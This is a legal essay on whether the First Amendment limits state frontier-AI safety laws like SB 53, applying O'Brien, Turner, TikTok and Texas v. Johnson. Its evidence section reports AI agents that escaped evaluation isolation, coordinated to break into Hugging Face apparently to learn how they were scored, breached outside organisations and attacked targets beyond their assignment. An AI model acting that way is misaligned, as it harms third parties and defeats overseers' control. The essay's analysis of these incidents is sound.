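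Salib argues that no one counts as the speaker of a language model's output. He contrasts language models with *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border officer in a totalitarian state. The game's designer controls nearly everything the player encounters in order to make a point. The makers of a language model want it to discuss almost anything, including subjects they know nothing about and opinions they would reject. They could not reliably put their own thoughts into its answers anyway, because they do not write its parameters and cannot predict its replies. He compares training a model with human feedback to raising an unruly child, whose words are still not the parents' speech.

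Salib argues that users are not speaking either, because they ask a question to get something they have not already thought of. The model, like a foreigner abroad, has no constitutional rights. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people who make it up, so if none of them speaks through the model, the company has no speech to protect. Other writers who deny First Amendment coverage rely on the speaker's knowledge. Columbia Journalism Review describes a theory of "speech certainty", under which words are speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it.

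The arguments against treating a model's output as its developer's speech are strongest when a general-purpose chatbot answers a stranger's question. Volokh and colleagues concede that the developer's claim is hard to judge when no one at the company could have predicted the text. They think the claim is stronger when a small team carefully tunes a model to express its own views. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, thinks the link between current chatbots' output and human authors is unbroken. He wants courts to test that link with evidence, such as how much of the training data people wrote and how far prompts shape the results.

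Making First Amendment coverage depend on a human author also faces a practical objection. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, warns that text seldom reveals who wrote it, that detection software is unreliable, and that officials would probably end up asking people to prove their identity before they post. This concern is weaker for a frontier safety law, which applies to a known developer and need not distinguish human posts from machine ones.

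Users also have a claim as speakers, since they draft, edit and research with models. Volokh and colleagues compare a model to a camera, and note that federal appeals courts protect people who film the police in public because the recording lets them speak later. Mark and Scher agree that text a person produces with a model can remain that person's speech even if the model distorts what they intended. Salib accepts that a model is like a tool, and would apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict tools for speech. The two camps disagree about whose speech the answers are, but either could apply the same review to a law that only kept the tool from the public.

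The disagreement has larger consequences when a law restricts answers based on their content. Salib argues that effective safety laws must do this, because officials can tell instructions for making a toxin from instructions for making bubble bath only by reading them. If the answers were protected speech, strict scrutiny would normally apply. A ban on recipes for the nerve agent VX might survive it. But because developers control their models imperfectly, Salib thinks regulators need a safety margin that also covers milder substances such as tear gas, and a court might find that margin too broad. The three enacted state laws avoid much of this problem because they let developers decide what their models will answer.

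### The rights of readers and listeners

A safety duty could face First Amendment review even if no developer ever speaks through a model, because the amendment also protects readers and listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the post office hold back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the addressee's rights, without finding that the foreign sender had any. It reasoned similarly in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), which protected advertisements of drug prices partly for the benefit of consumers.

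Volokh and colleagues regard readers' interests as the strongest argument for protecting AI output. Americans have a protected interest in reading Aristotle, though he has no constitutional rights, and a reader can learn from a chatbot even if its words express no one's views. They raise the example of a state restricting AI answers that criticize the government. A Lawfare article that doubts the First Amendment covers AI output agrees that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to make such criticisms. Barthold adds that a state can still violate readers' rights when it regulates the company instead of the reader. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court refused to let Los Angeles hold a bookseller liable for an obscene book regardless of what he knew, because he would have stocked fewer lawful books for his customers to buy.

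Salib grants that listeners have an interest but thinks it triggers only a weak test, which the government passes if its reason is "legitimate" and "bona fide". That test comes from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had kept out of the country. Courts defer heavily to the government on the admission of foreigners, so *Mandel* is an uncertain guide to a state law about software. *Lamont* is closer in that respect, but the law there singled out political propaganda, while a ban on release would apply to a dangerous model regardless of its politics.

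The harder problem is that a right to receive speech applies only if there is speech to receive. Mark and Scher compare model output to the crash of a falling tree, which does not become speech just because someone hears it. By contrast, Aristotle meant to communicate something, as did the Chinese government, whose magazine the addressee in *Lamont* wanted. Volokh and colleagues reply that the protection rests on the value of the words to the reader. The Supreme Court has not had to choose between these views because, until recently, people wrote nearly all text.

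### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, was one of the first judges to face the choice. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the service, and Google, which she accused of helping to build it. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred every claim because users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote.

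In May 2025 Conway ruled that the company could invoke its users' rights, as the Free Speech Center reported. Litigants usually cannot assert other people's rights, but courts make exceptions for sellers when a law restricts their customers. Conway cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which a beer vendor challenged an Oklahoma law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women. In a footnote she dismissed the idea that the chatbot had rights of its own, citing a similar remark an appeals court made in 1983 about a talking cat.

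The company still had to show that its users' rights were at stake, and it did not persuade Conway. The company had compared the chatbot with characters in video games and with people on social media, both of which involve protected expression. She replied that the comparison depends on how the media are alike, and the company had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. She also cited a concurrence in *Moody*, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

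Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that Character AI's output is speech "at this stage", so Courthouse News overstated the ruling when it reported that she had found that large language models are not speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, highlights this qualification. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, when a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and has no trial evidence. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, explains that the defendants had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. The parties settled in January 2026, according to Branum, so no appellate court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

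Barthold thinks the ruling is wrong because a human choice at an earlier stage should be enough. He points out that Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, and that a librarian does not know every opinion on the shelves. The Pollock comparison is imperfect because he could look at a finished canvas before showing it to anyone, while a developer does not see a model's answer before the user does. Barthold also objects that other courts have treated Barrett's question as a rule. He cites the Ninth Circuit's decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), so the point could matter in a challenge to SB 53.

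A developer that sued over a ban on releasing its model could cite Conway's ruling on users' rights to raise its users' interests. It would also have to explain why a model's output is speech, which Conway found the defendants had not done. It could support that explanation with evidence of how it selects data and trains the model to refuse requests.

### Offering a model to users

A release bar most directly stops a developer from offering access to a model, through a website or to other companies' software. The argument for First Amendment coverage is that a chatbot exists to produce words. Barthold rejects the reply that a chatbot is a product like any other, because books and films are products too, and a state cannot restrict a book by calling its ideas a defect. On this view, a developer that has to withhold a model is in the same position as the Los Angeles bookseller.

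The case against treating the building and release of a model as expression begins with law professor Tim Wu's distinction, which Salib discusses, between software meant to say something and software meant to do something. Frontier models also design proteins and write programs. No reader receives an idea when a model carries out a cyberattack on its own or escapes its developer's control, two of the risks that SB 53 covers. A ban on release based on such risks would still cut off people who wanted the model for reading and writing, but that loss does not by itself make the ban unconstitutional. The Lawfare article compares it to a ban on fires in a dry year, which would also temporarily stop protesters from burning effigies.

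A model's mix of expressive and non-expressive uses would hurt a developer that challenged a whole statute before the state had enforced it. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not properly examined the full range of what the challenged laws did. The developer would likewise have to address the uses of its model that express nothing, as well as the conversations.

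### Assuming coverage

Branum would ask whose rights a particular law burdens and whether the state can justify the burden, rather than whether AI output in general is speech. A court could also leave open whether the First Amendment applies, as Warren did with the draft card and as the Supreme Court did again in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) before upholding a law on the app's foreign ownership. This would be easy for most safety duties, because intermediate scrutiny applies whether the court treats a release as expressive conduct or a model as a tool for speech. The Lawfare writers expect the same standard even if weights have some expressive content, because courts already apply it to rules aimed at what code does.

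A judge who takes this approach still has to say what she is assuming. If she assumes that releasing a model is expressive conduct, or that users have an interest in it as a tool, she can apply the O'Brien conditions. If she assumes that a model's answers are fully protected speech, a duty that depends on the content of those answers may call for strict scrutiny instead.

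## Government power and the interest in preventing catastrophe

A judge who assumes that releasing a model is expressive conduct must next decide whether the government meets O'Brien's conditions. Two of these have little to do with speech: the duty must lie within the government's constitutional power, and it must further an important or substantial interest. A state can usually show that it has the power, and judges are unlikely to doubt that preventing mass death is important. The parties will mostly dispute the evidence that frontier models threaten such harm and that the duty would reduce the threat.

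### Sources of power

Chief Justice Warren addressed the power condition in O'Brien in one paragraph. Congress's power to raise armies let it require registrants, within reason, to cooperate with the draft system. The Supreme Court held that the draft-card statute, on its face, abridged speech no more than a law against destroying driving licences or tax records would. A government with authority over AI development could defend record-keeping and reporting duties in the same way.

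A state does not need a clause of the federal Constitution to authorize its safety laws, because it has a general power, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of its people. The Supreme Court relied on this power in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), when it let Massachusetts require smallpox vaccination. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. States have long used similar tools to regulate factories and hospitals.

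A developer could object that California is in effect regulating a national industry. The Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), letting California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were in other states. Because the ban applied to pork sold in California, the decision gives a state more support for regulating models offered to its residents than for regulating training that takes place elsewhere.

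Another objection is that the subject is too serious for a state to regulate. Rinehart (2024), in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, argued that if models are as dangerous as some people claim, the federal government should regulate them. This has some force as a policy argument, because a catastrophe would not stop at a state line. But states keep their police power over a danger, however grave, until Congress takes it away, as it did with the radiation hazards of nuclear power plants, which federal law largely reserves to federal regulators.

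Congress may do the same with AI. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal by two House members. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and would, for three years, bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". If Congress enacted that ban, a state law it covered would fail because federal law is supreme, and a court would not need to consider the First Amendment.

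Congress, unlike a state, must base each law on a power the Constitution gives it. For AI that would be the power to regulate commerce among the states. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995) the Supreme Court held that this power did not let Congress make it a crime to carry a gun near a school, because carrying a gun is not economic activity. Training a model with tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing and selling access to it across the country is plainly economic activity. A developer that gives its weights away has a slightly better argument that Congress cannot regulate it, but *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) probably defeats it. In that case the Court let Congress forbid people to grow marijuana at home for their own medical use, because home growing affects the national market.

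A president is in the weakest legal position when acting without Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized him to. Presidents therefore usually cite a statute when they order companies to do something. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

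The statute the government cites may not authorize its action. In August 2020 Trump used an emergency-powers law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to prohibit transactions with the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok. Federal courts blocked the prohibitions before they took effect because the act does not let a president regulate the exchange of informational materials. An order aimed at a single AI model, such as the one that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, also raises the question of whether a statute authorizes it. If none does, the order fails O'Brien's power condition no matter how dangerous the model is.

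### From an important interest to a real threat

Courts have accepted far smaller interests than preventing catastrophe, including quiet in the Sheep Meadow in Ward and undamaged park lawns in Clark. Lawfare also cites access to broadcast television and the prevention of petty crime, and calls avoiding the disasters listed in SB 1047 "undoubtedly a substantial government interest". Rinehart, who opposed SB 1047, did not dispute that, but he called the premise that advanced models will pose a threat "highly contested".

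His article also contains a calculation that shows why the size of a feared harm cannot settle the matter. He quotes a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten who applied a well-known formula for negligence, named after Judge Learned Hand, to SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. A person must take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

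B < P × L

The commenter set the loss (L) at $100 trillion, an estimate of the value of the world economy, and its probability (P) at 10 per cent. A company would then have to take any precaution costing less than $10 trillion, which is absurd. The same reasoning would make the O'Brien test useless, because a government could justify any limit on speech by naming a large enough disaster, without showing that the disaster was at all likely.

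O'Brien itself gives little protection against this, because Warren listed the uses of a draft card without asking for evidence that card burnings had hindered the draft. The Supreme Court began to require such evidence in two decisions about cable television.

### The Turner decisions

By 1992 more than 60 per cent of American households with a television subscribed to cable, and in nearly every town one company decided which channels they received. Cable companies competed with local broadcast stations for advertising. Congress feared that cable companies would drop those stations, and that the stations would then decline or close, leaving the 40 per cent of households without cable with less to watch. After three years of hearings, Congress overrode the President's veto to pass a law requiring all but the smallest cable systems to carry local stations. A system with more than 12 channels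 had to set aside up to a third of them for local commercial stations. Cable operators and programmers sued, arguing that these "must-carry" rules took away their choice of what to show.

In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), Justice Kennedy applied the O'Brien test and readily accepted that preserving free local television, a variety of sources and fair competition were important government aims. But he wrote that their importance "in the abstract" did not mean the must-carry rules would advance them. The government had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rules would alleviate them "in a direct and material way". Only three other justices joined this part of his opinion, but he took the standard from *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), in which a majority of the Supreme Court struck down Florida's ban on accountants soliciting clients uninvited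 and in person.

The government's evidence did not meet that standard. It relied mainly on a 1988 survey in which about 20 per cent of cable systems reported having dropped or refused at least one local station. The survey did not make clear when this had happened or how many stations the systems later restored. Nobody had shown that a dropped station had gone bankrupt, given up its licence or lost much revenue. The Court sent the case back for more evidence. Justice John Paul Stevens would have upheld the rules, but he voted with Kennedy's group to send the case back because otherwise no outcome would have had five votes.

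Kennedy also cautioned judges against demanding too much evidence from Congress. Legislators must often predict events without complete evidence. Congress can gather and weigh large amounts of data better than a court can, and it does not have to compile a formal record as an agency does. Courts therefore owe its predictions "substantial deference", but they must still check that it drew reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.

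Over the next 18 months the parties produced tens of thousands of pages of evidence, which was mixed. According to the 1997 decision on FindLaw, only 31 broadcast stations closed during the years without must-carry rules, while about 263 opened. But the broadcast industry's growth rate fell from 4.5 per cent in 1986 to 1.7 per cent by 1992, and its advertising revenue fell by 11 per cent in real terms between 1986 and 1991, though a recession might have explained some of the decline.

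The Court upheld the rules five to four. Kennedy wrote that judges should ask whether Congress's conclusion was reasonable and supported by substantial evidence, whether or not it was correct. Congress could treat the early closures as the start of a trend, and was "under no obligation to wait until the entire harm occurs". The burden was also modest, since 94.5 per cent of cable systems did not have to drop any programming.

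Dissenting in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Justice O'Connor (1997) insisted that courts have an "independent duty" to examine the government's case even where they defer to Congress's predictions. She wanted to know, among other things, which of the dropped stations would have qualified for carriage and what their markets were like. The majority answered that requiring this much detail would improperly burden a legislature. The vote was 5–4, so a challenger to an AI law will find considerable support in her opinion, although it does not bind lower courts.

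Kennedy also held both sides to the aims Congress had written, rejecting the government's suggestion that the loss of even a few stations would matter and the cable companies' reply that only the collapse of the whole industry would. A state defending SB 53 would presumably face the same rule. Because the statute is aimed at catastrophes, proof that AI agents sometimes cause small security breaches would help the state only if it supported a prediction of much larger harm.

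The level of scrutiny also determines which side loses when the evidence is uncertain. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California cited *Turner* to argue that the Supreme Court should defer to its legislature's reading of conflicting psychological studies on violent video games, which the state had banned from sale to minors. The Court refused because the ban depended on the games' content and so had to pass strict scrutiny, which ambiguous proof could not satisfy. A state with incomplete evidence about AI could well win under the intermediate scrutiny applied in *Turner* but lose under strict scrutiny.

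### TikTok v. Garland

The Supreme Court applied the Turner standard to a new technology in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). After courts blocked Trump's 2020 prohibitions on TikTok, its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement with federal officials, who found its proposals inadequate. In April 2024, Congress passed a statute by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. It prohibited services that distribute, maintain or update an app controlled by a "foreign adversary". The statute named TikTok and ByteDance and let the President designate other apps after a public process.

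TikTok could avoid the prohibition through a "qualified divestiture", a sale that the President determined would end Chinese control and any continuing cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or data sharing. The parties agreed that ByteDance could not complete a sale within the 270 days allowed, so in practice the law would close an app with 170 million American users on 19 January 2025. The federal appeals court in Washington assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law. The Supreme Court heard argument on 10 January and ruled on 17 January, in an unsigned opinion with no dissents.

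The justices first considered whether the First Amendment applied. The statute regulated who could own a company, and TikTok could cite no case treating such a rule as a direct regulation of expression. But closing the app would plainly burden its users' speech, and the Court has sometimes reviewed laws under the First Amendment when they disproportionately burden people engaged in expression. It assumed, without deciding, that this was such a law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor saw no need to assume this, because she thought earlier decisions left no doubt that the amendment applied.

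The government said the law was meant to stop China from collecting sensitive data on American users and from secretly altering what they saw. The Court found that the first reason, data collection, had nothing to do with the content of anyone's videos, and it applied intermediate scrutiny. It did not decide whether the second reason concerned content. TikTok argued that the second reason tainted the whole law, but the Court concluded from the record, including a House committee report mostly about data, that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone.

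TikTok did not dispute that keeping personal data from China was an important aim. It argued that the harm was improbable because China had more effective ways to gather intelligence. The Court replied that Congress could act on a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had never yet used ByteDance to obtain American users' data. The record showed a years-long Chinese effort to build datasets on Americans, and Chinese law required companies to hand over data on request. The justices gave the government's judgment extra weight because the subject was national security, where information is hard to obtain. They relied only on the public record, not on the classified evidence the government had submitted.

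The Court also thought the TikTok law fitted its purpose. The law banned the app only for as long as China controlled it, and the ban served the government's aim directly because the app's ordinary operation in the United States exposed the data. TikTok proposed alternatives, including disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and the security agreement it had already offered. The Court, following *Ward*, held that a content-neutral law does not fail merely because a less restrictive rule might be adequate. It distinguished *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), in which Massachusetts had restricted speech near abortion clinics without considering less restrictive measures that had worked elsewhere. Congress also did not need to cover every app that collects as much data, because it may address one part of a problem at a time.

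Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but had serious doubts that the law was content-neutral. He found the interest in protecting data compelling, and he relied heavily on the years officials had spent studying the problem and trying alternatives. He also wrote that he had too little time to reach the certainty he would have liked.

This case offers considerable support to a state defending a frontier AI law. The Court accepted a harm that had not yet happened, based on a foreign government's capability and incentives, and upheld a measure far harsher than a duty to run tests. However, the Court stressed that its holding was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. It also gave special deference to Congress and the President on national security. A state legislature has no foreign-policy role, so it could expect at most the ordinary deference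 of the Turner decisions. Those decisions speak of Congress, though *Brown* refused California that deference because of the level of scrutiny, not because California was a state.

### The evidence in 2026

When California passed SB 53 in September 2025, its legislators relied mostly on forecasts. They had *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom had commissioned from a group of academics, and the developers' published warnings. The evidence has grown considerably since then, and the strongest evidence concerns computer security.

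In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

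These episodes bear directly on two harms that SB 53 lists, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control, and show that such things can happen outside a laboratory. But METR thought the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, and none of these accounts describes harm anywhere near the statute's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

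The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has found similar behaviour under controlled conditions. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release with the safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, according to The Next Web in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent. The comparison is useful to a legislature because it suggests a trend, as the falling growth rate of broadcast stations did for Congress. The evidence is limited because customers do not receive the model without safeguards and the simulated attacks harmed no one.

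METR has also measured a rise in models' general ability. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that METR evaluated in March 2026. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. A model that can work alone for longer could do more damage, but the measure covers useful work in general and does not estimate the likelihood of any attack.

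Some of the best evidence comes from the companies that the laws regulate. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest level on its own scale of dangerous capabilities. A court could treat this almost as an admission. OpenAI had reason to avoid the rating, which led it to restrict access to the model's full cyber capabilities, and a developer that files such a rating under its own safety plan would struggle to argue in a lawsuit that the danger is imaginary. A sceptic would answer that companies also gain from advertising how powerful their products are, and that OpenAI wrote the scale and rated its own model.

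The evidence is weaker for biological weapons, which SB 53 also covers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work. Those who could use AI models did not do significantly better on the trial's main outcome. This is better evidence than any benchmark because the trial measured what people could do in a laboratory. However, a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and the models date from mid-2025, so the result does not prove that models give no help.

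Anthropic's assessment of a newer model concerned a different kind of user. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The two findings are compatible, because a model may help a trained team and still do little for a beginner. Together they give a state some support for its fear of biological weapons, but little that a judge could call a demonstrated effect.

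A state might not need to prove every danger it cites. In *TikTok*, the Court upheld the law on one of the government's two reasons after concluding that Congress would have acted for that reason alone. California could likewise argue that it would have required safety frameworks to prevent cyberattacks and loss of control even if AI gave no help with weapons.

A harder question is which evidence counts. New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. None of the three legislatures could have considered that attack, Astra's Critical rating or the British findings. In the 1997 Turner decision, the Court looked first at the evidence before Congress and then at what the parties had gathered during the lawsuit, which it treated as confirming a judgment that was already reasonable. Under that approach,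 the 2026 evidence would help a state show that its earlier forecast was sound. Congress or a state legislature acting now could rely on that evidence directly.

### The objection that the harm is speculative

Sceptics can make a reasonable case from the same material. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind these laws describe. The security incidents happened inside tests, the British result came from a simulation, and the one randomized trial of novices found no significant effect. In Turner, the Court sent the case back, despite three years of hearings behind the law, because nobody could identify a station that had been harmed. Rinehart argued in 2024 that SB 1047 imposed safety protocols on which experts had not agreed. He might say that if the threat and the remedy are both uncertain, the government has only asserted a danger and a way to prevent it.

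Rinehart's argument is partly out of date because Rinehart wrote before any of the 2026 incidents, when the models that SB 1047 would have covered were only beginning to appear. AI agents have since intruded on outside organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The absence of a catastrophe also matters less than it might seem, because the 1997 Turner decision and *TikTok* both allow a legislature to act before harm occurs. In *TikTok*, the Court did not require proof that American users' data had ever been misused.

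It is difficult to infer large incidents from small ones. In Turner, Congress predicted that more stations would fail because some already had and the cause was growing. Predicting a billion-dollar cyberattack from breaches that did limited damage requires a larger inference. A legislature can cite how fast capabilities have grown, METR's finding that hundreds of agents joined one attack, and a developer's judgment that its newest model belongs at the top of the developer's own danger scale. Whether this evidence makes the prediction reasonable is a matter of degree, and neither Turner decision sets a minimum probability. The state probably has enough evidence for cyberattacks and loss of control. Whether it has enough for biological weapons is less certain, and a judge who followed O'Connor would want much more.

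Private plaintiffs would have a harder time than a legislature in restricting AI development. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that on 12 November a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, warning of "catastrophic" risks. A court owes those groups no deference, so they will have to prove their case with evidence, whereas a legislature that fears the same harm needs only a reasonable prediction with substantial support.

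Under Turner, the government must still show that the duty will alleviate the harm in a direct and material way. A developer whose agents broke into other companies' systems during safety evaluations could argue that requiring more evaluations might lead to more break-ins. A state could respond that SB 53's duties on weight security, internal use and incident reports address the failures that allowed the break-ins. It would have a weaker argument for a law that required dangerous tests but included no rules for containing them.

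## Whether the duties are unrelated to suppressing expression

A state with solid evidence of danger must still satisfy O'Brien's third condition, that its interest be unrelated to suppressing free expression. A law that fails the second or fourth condition loses under intermediate scrutiny, but if it fails the third, the court applies strict scrutiny instead, under which a state with incomplete evidence about AI could well lose.

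### The burned flag

The main authority on this condition is the Supreme Court's *Texas v. Johnson* (1989). Gregory Lee Johnson burned an American flag in Dallas during the 1984 Republican National Convention, at a protest against the Reagan administration and some local companies. The fire injured nobody, but several witnesses said it had seriously offended them. Texas law made it a crime to physically mistreat a flag in a way the person knew would seriously offend people likely to see it or find out about it. Johnson received a year in prison and a $2,000 fine.

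In Texas v. Johnson, Justice William Brennan wrote for five of the nine justices that a court should first ask whether the conduct was expressive. Texas conceded that it was. The court then asks whether the state's interest is related to suppressing expression. O'Brien's test applies if the interest is unrelated, and a more demanding standard applies if it is related. A court disregards any interest that the facts do not involve. Brennan therefore disregarded one of Texas's two stated interests, preventing breaches of the peace, because no disturbance had occurred or threatened to.

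The other interest was preserving the flag as a symbol of nationhood and national unity. Brennan held that this was related to expression, because burning a flag threatens that symbol only when it communicates a message about the nation. Under Texas law, someone who burned a torn flag to dispose of it respectfully would have committed no offence. The Court therefore reviewed Johnson's conviction under the more demanding standard and found it unconstitutional.

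O'Brien burned his draft card and Johnson burned a flag, both in public to make a political point, but the two governments had different reasons to object. Burning a draft card deprives the draft system of a useful document even if nobody is watching, whereas Texas objected to flag burning because of what onlookers might conclude from it. One way to apply the condition is to ask whether the government would still have its reason for the rule if nobody took any message from the act. If it would, the rule is unrelated to suppressing expression.

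### Text, justification and motive

Whether a law is unrelated to suppressing expression is a separate question from whether its text distinguishes speech by content. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town let signs with an ideological message be as large as 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. Signs directing people to an event, such as a church's signs for its Sunday services, could be no larger than six square feet and could go up no more than 12 hours beforehand. The Supreme Court held that a law is content-based on its face if it applies to speech because of the topic or message, and that such a law is subject to strict scrutiny even if the government's reasons are innocent.

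The Court limited that rule in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). The city allowed digital signs on the premises of the business they advertised but not elsewhere. An appeals court considered this rule content-based because an official had to read a sign to know whether it advertised something on the site. The Supreme Court disagreed because the words mattered only for determining where the sign stood relative to what it advertised. But it warned that a legislature cannot avoid *Reed* by replacing a restriction on a topic with one on a "function or purpose" that amounts to the same thing.

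The third condition concerns the justification the government gives in court. The private motives of a law's sponsors are a separate matter, and in O'Brien Chief Justice Warren declined to treat them as grounds for striking down a law. A statute with neutral wording can still fail the condition. After Johnson's case, Congress passed a new flag law that did not mention offence and punished anyone who knowingly burned or mutilated a flag. The Supreme Court struck it down in *United States v. Eichman* (1990), again by five votes to four, because the government's only reason for protecting privately owned flags was still what the flag stood for.

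SB 53 applies to developers according to computing power and revenue, which have nothing to do with what a model says. But its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and much of that help would consist of words about a particular subject. A challenger could cite Reed to argue that the definition is content-based, and Johnson to argue that the reason behind it is related to suppressing expression. The state would respond, citing Austin, that a rule is not content-based merely because someone must read a model's answer to see whether it helps build a weapon.

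### The argument for the duties

A state can defend its safety law on the third condition in five steps:

1. The condition concerns the interest that a law serves, so a law may cut off a great deal of speech and still satisfy it, as the TikTok law did.
2. The interest behind the safety laws is preventing mass casualties and very large losses of property.
3. The state would want to prevent those harms even if no one read a word that the model produced.
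4. The duties depend on what a model can do, or what people can do with it. A model that condemns chemical weapons and one that praises them face the same rules.
5. The state's interest is therefore unrelated to suppressing expression, and any burden on speech is incidental.

Lawfare makes this argument about model weights. SB 1047 would have restricted their release because they give people dangerous capabilities, whatever they might express.

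### The objection

Opponents can accept that the state wants to prevent deaths and still reject the claim that it would want the same rule if no one read the model's words. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some of the listed harms need a person to carry them out. Somebody has to make the nerve agent.
2. A chatbot helps that person by answering questions.
3. The answers are useful only if the person reads and understands them.
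4. The state therefore has a reason to restrict those answers only because of what they communicate, which was the flaw in Texas's flag law.
5. The tests examine the same communication. Lawfare describes "red teaming", in which experts use creative prompts to try to make a model design a novel bioweapon. The model fails if it complies, and somebody has to judge the content of its answer to know whether it did.

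The two sides disagree about how far *Texas v. Johnson* reaches. On a broad reading, an interest is related to expression whenever the harm depends on an audience understanding what someone said. On a narrow reading, it is related only when the harm is what the audience comes to think or feel. The narrow reading covers Texas's fear that onlookers would think less of the nation. It does not cover a state's worry about a recipe for nerve gas, because the harm comes from the gas and not from readers believing the recipe is correct.

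The narrow reading fits the facts of Johnson's case, but other decisions favour the broad one. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to apply O'Brien to a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, because people broke the ban by communicating a message. It still upheld the ban under closer review. The "secondary effects" cases let cities control where adult cinemas open in order to reduce crime nearby, but they do little to help a state because the Court has refused to count the effect of words on their audience as secondary.

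The most useful appeals court ruling for AI on this question is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Film studios had obtained an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court agreed that computer code can be speech, because programmers read it, but upheld the order under intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what the program made a computer do. It contrasted code with a blueprint or a recipe, which produces nothing until a person understands it, decides to use it and acts. A state could cite that passage to defend rules about software that acts on its own, though a developer could also cite it against rules about a chatbot that writes recipes.

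### Four models

The gap between harm through action and harm through information is easiest to see when a court has one capability in front of it.

An AI agent that breaks into a server sends commands to machines, and the break-in succeeds whether or not any person understands them. An evaluator can put the agent in a simulated network and record whether it gets in. Although the commands are text and evaluators read the logs, under *Austin* a rule is not content-based merely because applying it requires reading. The state's interest in preventing break-ins resembles the government's interest in preserving draft cards in *O'Brien*, so a safety duty should pass this part of the test.

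An agent can also get into a company's systems by posing as its technical staff and writing to an employee to ask for a password. That harm depends on words a person reads and believes, but the state still has a good answer, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud. SB 53 similarly includes extortion and theft by false pretences, which criminals commit largely with words, among the crimes a model might commit without human oversight.

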